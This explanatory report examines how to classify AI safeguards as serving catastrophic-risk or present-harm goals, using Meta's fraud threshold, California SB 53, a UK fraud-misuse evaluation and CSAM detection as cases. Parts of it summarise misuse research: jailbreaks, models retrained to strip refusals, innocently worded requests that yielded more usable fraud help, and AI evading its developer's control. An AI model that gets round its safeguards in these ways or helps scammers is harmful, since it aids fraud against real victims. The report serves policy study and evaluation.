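# Classifying AI safeguards that serve both catastrophic-risk and present-harm goals

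## The two kinds of safeguard and the choices a coder makes

AI safeguards are rules, commitments, technical tools and institutions meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from artificial intelligence. Examples include statutes, chatbot filters and companies' promises to test models before release. People who write about AI policy often sort safeguards by goal. Catastrophic-risk safeguards address rare, very large harms, such as those from mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Present-harm safeguards address harms that already happen to identifiable people, such as scams, sexual deepfakes and discrimination.

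Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a clear example of a catastrophic-risk safeguard. It is a frontier safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have their own. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which maps 32 governance instruments, describes all four companies' frameworks as ranked risk tiers tied to tests for dangerous capabilities, with internal review boards as the only enforcement. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a present-harm safeguard. It bars employers from screening candidates with such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

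A safeguard's producer is whoever gets the credit for it. The producer is easy to identify in these two cases, since a company wrote the scaling policy and a city council passed the hiring law. Both cases also fit the producer pattern, a common claim that AI developers made most of the safeguards against catastrophe, while governments and civil society made most of the safeguards against harms already under way. Many other safeguards are harder to place. A dual-goal safeguard is one that a reasonable person could put in both groups. If there are many of these, whether the pattern holds depends a good deal on who labels them and how.

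### What the numbers support

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments against 29 kinds of risk to see which risks existing rules cover. The instruments include the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic's scaling policy and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 joint statement by governments. Franklin chose them for prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI (the most capable models of the day).

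The scale runs from 0 to 3. An instrument that never mentions a risk gets 0, and one that mentions it without any working provision gets 1, which is the most that fine words in a preamble can earn. Specific requirements or recommended practices get 2. A 3 needs audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body behind the provisions. Across all 609 combinations of instrument and risk the average was 0.64. Franklin groups the risks into eight domains, and four of them bear on the producer pattern:

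| Risk domain | Anthropic's policy | DeepMind's framework | EU AI Act | Average of all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| Security and conflict | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Human and societal | 0.3 | 0.3 | not given | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.3 | 0.0 | not given | 0.30 |

On security and conflict, a voluntary company document scores 2.3, while the most comprehensive binding AI law in the world scores 0.5. On human and societal risks, the same company document scores only 0.3. Franklin's explanation is that institutions cover the risks they already have the means to address. Developers already have safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and deploying models safely also lets them keep building larger ones. They have much less reason to write rules about job losses or their own market power.

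So the developers' half of the producer pattern seems well supported. The matrix offers little evidence for the other half, that governments and civil society specialise in present harms. If they did, they should score higher on human and societal risks, but the average there is 0.35. The Anthropic and DeepMind policies score 0.3 each, and the other nineteen instruments average about 0.36. Governments do lead on enforcement, since almost all of the few 3s went to the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

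That result calls for some caution because "human and societal" is a poor stand-in for present harm. Franklin discusses neglected harms such as labour displacement and cognitive atrophy, but not scams or sexual deepfakes. A sample chosen for relevance to frontier AI will also tend to leave out the deepfake statutes and hiring laws that governments would point to.

Franklin was also the only scorer, and a second would probably have caught an inconsistency in the results. The post reports that no voluntary or corporate instrument earned a 3 on any risk, yet it gives one such policy a domain score of 2.3, which cannot be the average of scores no higher than 2. Either some risks did get a 3 or the domain scores are not plain averages. Even a score of 2.0, though, would be four times the EU AI Act's 0.5. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, by a team from Georgetown University and MIT,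 compared five language models with six human reviewers before using one model to label more than 950 documents. Franklin did publish the scores, excerpts and reasoning, so anyone can repeat the scoring.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability with a language model's help and sorted those into eight topics. Company research clustered on alignment (making a model behave as its designers intend) and on testing before release. Ethics and bias had become largely a university subject.

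Strauss and colleagues then ran a keyword search for high-risk areas of real-world use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of company papers touched on any of these, against 6% of university papers. The gap was wider for misinformation, with 53 university papers and 8 company papers after adjusting for shared authorship. That is a ratio of more than six to one, in a sample where universities outnumbered companies by a little over two to one.

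This supports the producer pattern less strongly than it first appears to. The difference is only two percentage points, which mostly suggests that everyone neglects these areas, and the sample includes no governments. The most important limitation is that the study measures research rather than safeguards. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, even though they describe content moderation as widely deployed. Developers evidently run many filters that they never write papers about, so a count of papers misses them, including many that deal with present harms.

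Some evidence also counts against the governments' half of the pattern. Kinza Yasar, writing for TechTarget in 2026, argues that governments react quickly to fears about cybersecurity and national security, and much more slowly to concerns about fairness, labour and concentrated power. Her main example is a US executive order that set up voluntary early government access to advanced models, which followed reports that an Anthropic model could find and exploit software flaws very quickly. The article is one journalist's reading of recent events, and it mostly quotes people who sell AI governance or AI products. But if she is right, governments are taking up concerns that the pattern attributes to developers.

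### Severity and time

Safeguards are hard to classify partly because "catastrophic" describes how severe a harm is and "present" describes when it occurs. A harm can be both, or it can be neither if it is mild and has not happened yet.

The best illustration is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous answers and could revise their own (the Delphi method). For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or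 privacy.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5%. False or misleading information, which most people would class as a present harm, was at 12.8%. Even if organisations and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, all 24 risks, including fraud, loss of privacy and unfair discrimination, stayed above 5%. The experts' definitions, set out in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put scams and biological weapons under the same heading, malicious actors and misuse.

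Discrimination can count as a catastrophe if it is severe enough. The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, including differential treatment, which ranges from noticeable bias at the lowest level to systemic oppression at global scale at the highest. Present harms can also be large enough to count as catastrophes. In pilot work, the team first set the minimum for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Those risks would have counted as catastrophic under the draft scale.

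The percentages are open to some doubt. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and they rated only the risks in their own areas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and they present the numbers as summaries of belief. Even if the true odds were a tenth of those reported, the overlap would remain, because it comes from how people define the categories.

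Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ enormously. California's SB 53, which LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists as passed on 29 September 2025, regulates the developers of the largest models. The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in a public database of AI policy documents, sets the bar at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and a frontier model has to contribute to it materially in one of three ways:

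- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

In California's definition of catastrophic risk, theft includes theft by false pretense, so a large enough fraud by an unsupervised AI system can qualify.

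An AI-enabled attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under California's threshold of more than 50 people, but the survey's five-level scale would put it at level three, "substantial", which covers 1 to 99 casualties. California's number is arbitrary. An early California Assembly analysis of the bill gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later one gives it as more than 50. A coder who files measures under "catastrophic" has to adopt an existing threshold or invent one, and the existing thresholds differ by more than four orders of magnitude.

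SB 53 also fits the producer pattern poorly because it is a safeguard against catastrophe passed by a state legislature. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, contrasts the statute's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

### Five choices, and an invented law

A coder is a person or model that labels documents or measures by following a written coding rule. Five choices in that rule can determine whether the producer pattern appears to be true: which documents are in scope, what counts as one item, where the coder looks for the goal, who gets the credit, and whether an item may have two labels.

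An invented law illustrates all five. Suppose a state legislature passes a Customer Verification Act with four sections. Section 1 requires companies that sell access to powerful AI models to check each customer's identity, and section 2 requires them to keep the records for five years. Section 3 lets victims of online impersonation demand that a company close the account responsible, and section 4 sets up a helpline for those victims. The only purpose given in the preamble is to stop would-be makers of biological weapons from working anonymously. In practice, the identity check mostly catches stalkers and impersonators who open accounts under false names. A developer designed the check two years before the Act and put it in its usage policy, a charitable foundation paid for the technical standard, and a contractor now runs the check.

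**Scope.** If the coder collects only statutes and bills, the dataset will include the Act but not the developer's usage policy, and it will attribute nearly everything to governments. For example, the roughly 1,000 documents behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* are mostly proposals from US government bodies, and the map includes a warning about this. If the coder adds companies' frontier safety frameworks but not their usage policies, developers appear in the data only in their catastrophic-risk role, and the identity check is still left out. A broader collection gives a different impression. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes a 2024 taxonomy of 314 risk categories that Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues drew from government regulations and the policies of 16 companies. Three of its four main headings are content safety, societal risks, and legal and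 rights-related risks.

The count depends on what the coder treats as one safeguard. The Act is a single catastrophic-risk safeguard if the coder counts it as one law and takes its goal from the preamble, but it is two of each kind if the coder counts by section, because sections 3 and 4 plainly serve people who have already been harmed. The same choice arises with real documents. SB 53 lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must cover, so it could be one item or ten. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers, which could count as twelve safeguards or as one kind of safeguard that twelve companies adopted. Neither count measures the quality of the frameworks, whose median score for risk governance in that assessment was 20%.

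A coder can read a safeguard's goal from its stated purpose or from its mechanism, and the two can differ. An identity check, for example, may have a preamble about biological weapons but stop anyone who needs a false name. Two coders who go by stated purpose will usually agree, since they are reading the same words, but drafters pick those words to win votes or please regulators. Mechanism is closer to what the measure does, but the coder then has to judge effects, and almost any general-purpose control can be argued into both groups. Some measures barely have a goal to read. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts measures by type, such as board oversight and whistleblower protection, and a whistleblower can report a biased hiring model as easily as a dangerous one.

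**Producer.** A coder could name at least four parties as the producer of the identity check: the developer that designed it, the legislature that required it, the foundation that funded the standard and the contractor that operates it. California's SB 53 raises the same problem. In the act's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already adopted frontier frameworks voluntarily. The act then makes such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Their producer is industry if the coder credits whoever designed them, but California if the coder credits whoever made them binding. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues doesn't settle the choice, because its panel gave high responsibility to both general-purpose developers and governance bodies for nearly all of the 24 risks. The panel was also judging who should act and who is able to,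 whereas a coder needs to know who did act.

Goal and producer interact. Treat the identity check as one item, consider only the legislature and the developer, and there are already four possible results:

| | Credit the legislature | Credit the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal read from the preamble | Government, catastrophic risk: counts against the pattern | Developer, catastrophic risk: counts for it |
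| Goal read from what the check does | Government, present harm: counts for it | Developer, present harm: counts against the pattern |

The check is the same in all four cells. A coder could defend putting it in any of them, but two of those choices support the producer pattern and the other two contradict it.

**Two labels.** The coder could mark the check as dual-goal. Many classification schemes do not allow this. The taxonomy behind the expert survey put each risk in its single most relevant category, although Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in two. A single-label rule makes the totals add up to 100%, but every hard case then depends on a tie-break that may never appear in the published results. A two-label rule keeps the overlap visible but makes the pattern harder to test. For example, if the legislature counts as the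 producer, the identity check adds one to the government total in both columns, so the difference between them does not change.

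## Fraud carried out at scale

Most people would call scams a present harm, since they happen every day to identifiable victims. Meta also treats them as a possible catastrophe. Its Frontier AI Framework (2025) lists six outcomes bad enough to justify holding back a model. Three involve chemical or biological weapons, two involve hacking, and the sixth is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams".

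Long-form scams play out over many messages. Meta's example is pig butchering, in which a scammer spends weeks or months befriending someone online before talking them into a fake investment. In Meta's scenario, an AI system does all the work, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than criminals now pay for such services on the black market.

Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026 and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In this second version, the outcome covers "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". The scenario now includes phishing and impersonation, and a model can qualify by automating some of the steps rather than all.

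The consequences changed too. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios if Meta could not reduce the risk. Under the new version, a model only has to "substantially contribute" to a scenario to count as high-risk, but Meta can still release it once safeguards lower the risk. A model that helps with fraud now meets the threshold more easily, but meeting it restricts Meta less.

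### Meta's four tests

Meta says it includes an outcome only if it passes four tests, which are nearly the same in both versions:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using existing tools.
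- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the damage at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Fraud is plainly plausible, and whether it is catastrophic depends on how one adds up the losses. It also seems to pass the net new test, though this is harder to judge because criminals already run scams on an industrial scale and only the cost and volume would be new. Meta's scenario relies on the lower cost. One could object that almost any crime would count as new if lower cost were enough, but a large enough drop in cost does change what criminals can do. A scam centre that pays people to chat with victims is limited by its number of staff, whereas Meta describes an AI system that runs tens of thousands of realistic accounts at once.

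The second version also fixes a problem with this test. In 2025, Meta compared the outcome with what existing tools allowed. As scammers adopted AI models, those models would have counted as existing tools, and AI-driven fraud would eventually have stopped counting as new. Meta now compares the outcome with what would be possible in a world without general-purpose AI.

Fraud does much worse on the last test. Long-form scams are slow by design, and losses build up one victim at a time, while banks can freeze accounts and platforms can remove scammers. The best argument that fraud passes is that Meta cannot recall the models it has often published for anyone to download, but an irreversible release doesn't put the fraud beyond remedy. In the second version, Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fail the tests because they unfold gradually or are partly remediable, and it leaves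 those to its other safety processes. Fraud fits this description rather well, yet it is still on the list. Perhaps that is because Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers look for victims, but this is a guess.

### Other developers' frameworks

No other large developer seems to have followed Meta. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026, and only Meta's mentions fraud. Anthropic's threshold covers sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Amazon's covers finding and exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI's adds automated operations against well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's covers help with "high impact cyber attacks" that increases expected harm at a severe scale, which would include mass fraud only if fraud counts as a cyberattack.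 Microsoft mentions phishing, but at its "medium" level, below the level for highly disruptive attacks.

The Forum's table includes only thresholds on which there is consensus, so a framework could mention fraud elsewhere. But if the industry generally treated fraud at scale as a catastrophic risk, fraud would probably appear in more than one company's row.

### How Meta tests for fraud

Meta gives a model harder hacking tests if it solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. It has published no such threshold for fraud. Instead, experts identify what limits scammers today, and Meta then tests whether a model would remove those limits.

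For Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, the firm Charlemagne Labs analysed the costs of running scams such as pig butchering. It found that AI could help most with steps other than persuading the victim, such as automated hacking and research on targets. Meta still tested persuasion, because existing evaluations did not cover persuasion over several turns. Muse Spark played a scammer in 852 scenarios and tried to get a simulated victim, secretly instructed to be sceptical, to click a link or install software. Another model scored the scammer from 0 to 100 on how believable and consistent it was and how long it kept up the act. Muse Spark scored 57.3, slightly above the 54.0 scored by the best of four freely downloadable models. Meta judged the gain too small to cause a catastrophe and rated the risk below "high".

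That judgment may well be right, but the test is weak evidence for it, because the conversations ran for at most five turns and pig butchering takes weeks. The results in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) are even harder to interpret. The updated model scored 5.1 on the Charlemagne benchmark, and Meta doesn't explain the drop where it reports the score. A different turn limit might explain it, since Meta warned in April that scores are comparable only when the limit is the same. The report also describes the comparison models as open-weight (free for anyone to download), but the chart shows GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which is open-weight.

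Meta's filters made a much bigger difference than any change in persuasive skill. Muse Spark complied with 68.8% of requests to act as a scammer without the filters, while the Meta AI assistant complied with at most 0.4% with them. The filters stop a lone romance scammer the same way they stop an industrial operation. A coder who classifies safeguards by mechanism would probably label them as present harm, while one who follows the framework would label them as catastrophic risk.

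### A government evaluation

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have also tested models for fraud, but with a focus on harm to people today. Their paper, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), measures how much practical help criminals can get from chatbots. It builds partly on cases that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025, in which people used AI to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing messages. So both developers were tracking fraud, even though neither names it in its cyber thresholds.

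With advice from police and policy officials, the team wrote scripts for romance scams, identity theft and CEO fraud, in which someone poses as an executive to trick staff into sending money. Each script covers six stages of the crime: planning, researching the target, faking an identity, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. Each stage has an opening prompt and a follow-up. The team wrote versions for lone amateurs, lone technical experts and organised groups, each in an openly malicious form and an innocent-sounding one, such as a request for help with a security presentation. They then ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models and repeated each one five times.

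Another model graded the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 6 on two scales. Actionability measures whether a criminal could use the material, and information access measures whether it improves on what experts thought a web search would find. On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic advice, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning the material is ready to use. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2.

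Safeguards mattered more than how large or new a model was. Two "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their refusals, gave ready-to-use material 22.5% of the time. Wording requests innocently raised the average actionability score across all models by 0.86 points. Simple jailbreaks (instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards) made no measurable difference, though more sophisticated ones probably would.

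The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a shorter summary of the work, attributes the most useful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails. The paper's numbers make that doubtful. The two uncensored models produced roughly one in fifteen of all the answers. If 22.5% of their answers were ready to use, they would account for only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers, with the rest coming from models that had not been uncensored.

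The generally low scores also warrant some caution because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the team tested only text, while much of the reported AI fraud uses fake images and video.

The evaluation's stated purpose is to address crimes that are already common. It breaks a crime into stages and measures how much a model helps with each, which is much the same method developers use for catastrophic risks. A coder who sorted evaluations by method would have trouble telling the institute's work from Meta's.

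### Two American rules

The US Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule is a much more conventional consumer-protection measure. Since April 2024 it has barred people from posing as a business or a government agency, and it lets the commission sue for refunds and civil penalties. In February 2024 the commission proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI deepfakes. The rule in force applies whatever tools a scammer uses. A coder who collects only measures that mention AI would leave it out but include the US ruling on AI voices in robocalls, which covers a closely related trick.

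California's SB 53 covers fraud as part of catastrophic risk, because its clause on unsupervised AI systems includes "theft by false pretense". This means getting someone to hand over property by lying to them, which describes most scams. The term appears both in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, and in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins on the law as enacted.

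Few scams would meet the other conditions, though. If a scam centre's staff choose the victims and direct the AI, there is meaningful human oversight, so the clause does not apply, however much money they take. This excludes much of what Meta is worried about, since its scenario involves criminals using AI to expand their business. The clause and Meta's scenario overlap most when a person starts an automated scam and then leaves it alone, but it is unclear whether starting it would count as oversight. The loss must also exceed $1 billion in a single incident, not counting any fall in share value.

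Even so, the clause may matter for developers that have ignored fraud. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin. Since then, large developers have had to explain how they assess catastrophic risk as California defines it. A framework that covers only hacking and weapons arguably leaves a gap.

### Adding up the losses

Whether fraud is catastrophic depends heavily on whether one adds up the losses. Mai and colleagues cite UK figures for CEO fraud and romance fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission publishes the losses that Americans report to it. Against California's $1 billion threshold, they compare as follows:

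| What the coder counts | Loss | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| One CEO fraud in the UK, on average | over £10,000 | No |
| All UK romance fraud in a year | £106 million | No |
| US impostor scams reported in 2024 | $2.95 billion | Yes |
| All US fraud reported in 2024 | $12.5 billion | Yes |

None of these figures separates out the scams that used AI. Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely specify which models criminals used, so nobody can say how much of the $12.5 billion an AI safeguard might have prevented.

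There is a good case for adding up the harm from many separate frauds. A thousand people who each lose their savings to a different fraud are as badly off as a thousand victims of a single theft. AI could also increase fraud by making many small criminals slightly more effective, and a rule that covers only single large events would not address this. The Frontier Model Forum lists it as an open question for its members whether to worry about help that accumulates across many novice attackers, or only about help that lets one actor carry out a huge attack.

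Adding up losses across many incidents can make almost any common harm a catastrophe. Ordinary shoplifting across a whole country also passes $1 billion in a year. If every common harm counts as catastrophic, the label no longer distinguishes catastrophic risks from present harms.

A reasonable compromise is to add up only the losses that share a cause. At the UK average, around 75,000 CEO frauds would total $1 billion. Hardly anyone would call them an incident if 75,000 criminals committed one each, but "single incident" seems a fair description if one operator's AI system commits them all in a month. It is unclear under California's definition whether such a campaign is one incident or 75,000. Meta's framework avoids the problem by requiring only "significant financial loss", without setting a figure or limiting the loss to one event.

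If a coder classifies mass fraud the same way for both safeguards, one supports the producer pattern and the other counts against it. If the coder adds up the losses and treats mass fraud as a catastrophe, Meta's fraud entry supports the pattern because a developer produced a catastrophic-risk safeguard, but the impersonation rule counts against it because a government produced one too. If the coder does not add up the losses, both safeguards deal with a present harm, so the impersonation rule supports the pattern and Meta's entry counts against it. Both support the pattern only if the coder accepts each producer's own description, with Meta describing fraud as a catastrophe and the Federal Trade Commission describing it as a consumer problem.

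## Classifiers for child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a present harm by almost any definition. It includes photos and videos of real abuse, as well as realistic images that offenders make with AI, often from pictures of real children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-made CSAM since 2023. The safeguards are harder to classify than the harm, because developers use many of the same tools to stop people from getting help with weapons.

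### How companies find the images

Hash matching finds copies of images that someone has already identified. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, a bit like a fingerprint. The process has four steps:

1. NCMEC's analysts review a reported image at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM.
2. NCMEC adds the image's hash to a list. By the end of 2025 it had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.
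3. A company that uses the list computes a hash for each image its users upload.
4. If the new hash matches one on the list, the company can block the image without anyone having to look at it again.

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if someone crops or resizes the picture. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are similar when two pictures look similar. Meta's PDQ, one of the tools listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, works this way. The company decides how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

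Hash matching cannot find an image that nobody has reported yet. British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for files in a police database of known CSAM, but the scan misses anything not in the database, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet on a new law. AI makes this gap more serious because an image generator can produce new pictures indefinitely.

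Classifiers are meant to fill the gap. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a new image is to be illegal. The company picks a cut-off, and the classifier flags every image that scores above it.

Some companies use separate tools to detect sexual content and to estimate age. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, describe this approach at Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios. Metaphysic says its sexual-content detection is around 95% accurate and its age estimation is generally less accurate. The French developer Mistral removes all nudity from its training images, so it doesn't have to judge age.

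### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company runs a classifier on 10 million images, 1,000 of which are illegal. The classifier detects 95% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legal ones.

| | Illegal images | Legal images |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | about 9,989,000 |

Only about 9% of the flags are correct. Nearly 10 million of the pictures are legal and just 1,000 are illegal, so even a very low false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

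A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 illegal images, the share of correct flags would still be about 9%. For half the flags to be right, the company would have to cut false alarms to roughly one in 10,500 legal images.

The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on where the company uses the classifier. If 1 in 100 images were illegal, about 91% of the flags would be right. The same tool could therefore be fairly reliable on accounts already under suspicion and very unreliable on a huge collection of ordinary pictures.

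### From a flag to a report

Flagged files normally go to a human moderator. Since the queue can be very long, some tools help sort it. For example, Google's Content Safety API gives each file a priority for review.

US law requires companies to report CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but using NCMEC's hash list to look for it is voluntary. In 2024, the REPORT Act extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes.

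NCMEC's staff then label the files with details such as the type of content and the child's estimated age range, and software identifies duplicates. Of the images that companies submitted in 2025, 48% were unique. NCMEC refers a report to the police if it includes enough detail, usually user information, imagery and a possible location. It classes reports with less detail as "informational". In 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

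A report is therefore only as useful as the information the company includes. In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports had too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place.

### The same machinery screens for weapons

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes child-safety checks and other misuse checks as parts of one system. The company compares uploaded images with databases of known CSAM and runs classifiers for other kinds of misuse. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can stop Claude's answer, investigate the account or add instructions that steer the answer, a step it illustrates with spam and malware. A separate Anthropic document on child safety lists very similar steps: warnings, changes to the prompt, account restrictions and, for severe or repeated abuse, bans.

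Anthropic also uses classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its plan for meeting the standard describes classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline.

OpenAI checks images uploaded to ChatGPT with a classifier and hash matching from Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds child-protection software. If the tools detect child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT refuses the request. OpenAI also bans the accounts of users who try to get sexual stories about children.

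Safeguards against CSAM only partly overlap with those against catastrophic risks. Hash matching is little use against someone asking for help with a weapon, because the request will rarely be a copy of a known file. Anthropic gives some users models without the ASL-3 restrictions, presumably because biologists have good reasons to ask about pathogens. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for CSAM. Under US law, reports of CSAM go to a national clearinghouse, but there seems to be no equivalent for individual users who ask a chatbot about weapons.

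Hash matching also works on terrorist propaganda, which people copy and share. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the UK's digital and culture department, announced new codes from the regulator Ofcom on 16 November 2026. Porn sites will have to use hash matching to find CSAM, and other platforms will have to use it to find terrorist material.

The labels depend on what the coder counts as one safeguard. If each classifier is one item, a CSAM classifier is a present-harm safeguard and a weapons classifier is a catastrophic-risk safeguard. The reviewers and the system for banning accounts serve both goals, so a coder who counts them would label them dual-goal.

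### What the NCMEC figures count

In NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the number of reports linked to generative AI rises from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. This looks like an explosion of AI-made abuse images, but most of the 2025 reports were about something else:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in Amazon's AI training data | 1.1 million |
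| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| AI involved in some way, but the report doesn't explain how | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

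*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, explains why most AI-related reports came from Amazon. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox for generative AI, and Amazon ticked it whenever it found known CSAM while scanning its training data. Amazon made 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and by its own account none of them involved AI-generated material. OpenAI made another 75,027, leaving about 30,000 from everyone else.

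Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved CSAM. The company said it deliberately set its matching threshold low enough to produce "a high percentage of false positives". This is the base-rate problem on a huge scale, apparently with no human reviewers to remove the false alarms. NCMEC could not remove them either, because Amazon sent neither the files nor their hashes, according to NCMEC's reply to Pfefferkorn. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called Amazon "an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

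Without Amazon's training-data reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, which is six times the 2024 total instead of 22 times. This comparison is still rough because the 2024 total of 67,000 may include some of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division made that year.

NCMEC also gives a narrower figure of 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM. That appears to be the sum of three rows in the table (7,000, 30,000 and 145,000). If so, about four-fifths of the reports involve users who engaged with or altered a file without a text prompt. Some of them may only have uploaded an existing abuse image to an AI service, which is a serious crime but doesn't create a new image.

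The checkbox can also lead to undercounting. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000.

Pfefferkorn concludes that there are very few reports of AI-generated CSAM and calls this really good news. She is right about Amazon, but other evidence is less reassuring. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts assess the images themselves, found 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025. The UK government's factsheet gives this as a 26,385% increase, which implies only 13 in 2024. IWF found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The problem is growing quickly, but the 1.5 million figure is a poor measure of it.

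The Amazon episode also shows that report counts can mislead people who use them to judge developers. Amazon scanned its training data extensively, which is a safeguard, yet for six months the published figures made its products look uniquely prone to generating abuse images.

### Who produced the safeguards

Civil society, governments and developers all contributed to hash matching, so a coder could credit almost any of the parties involved. NCMEC maintains its hash list and runs the CyberTipline with support from the US Department of Justice. Meta and YouTube designed two of the matching tools. American companies choose whether to use hash matching, but Ofcom's codes will make it compulsory for porn sites in the UK.

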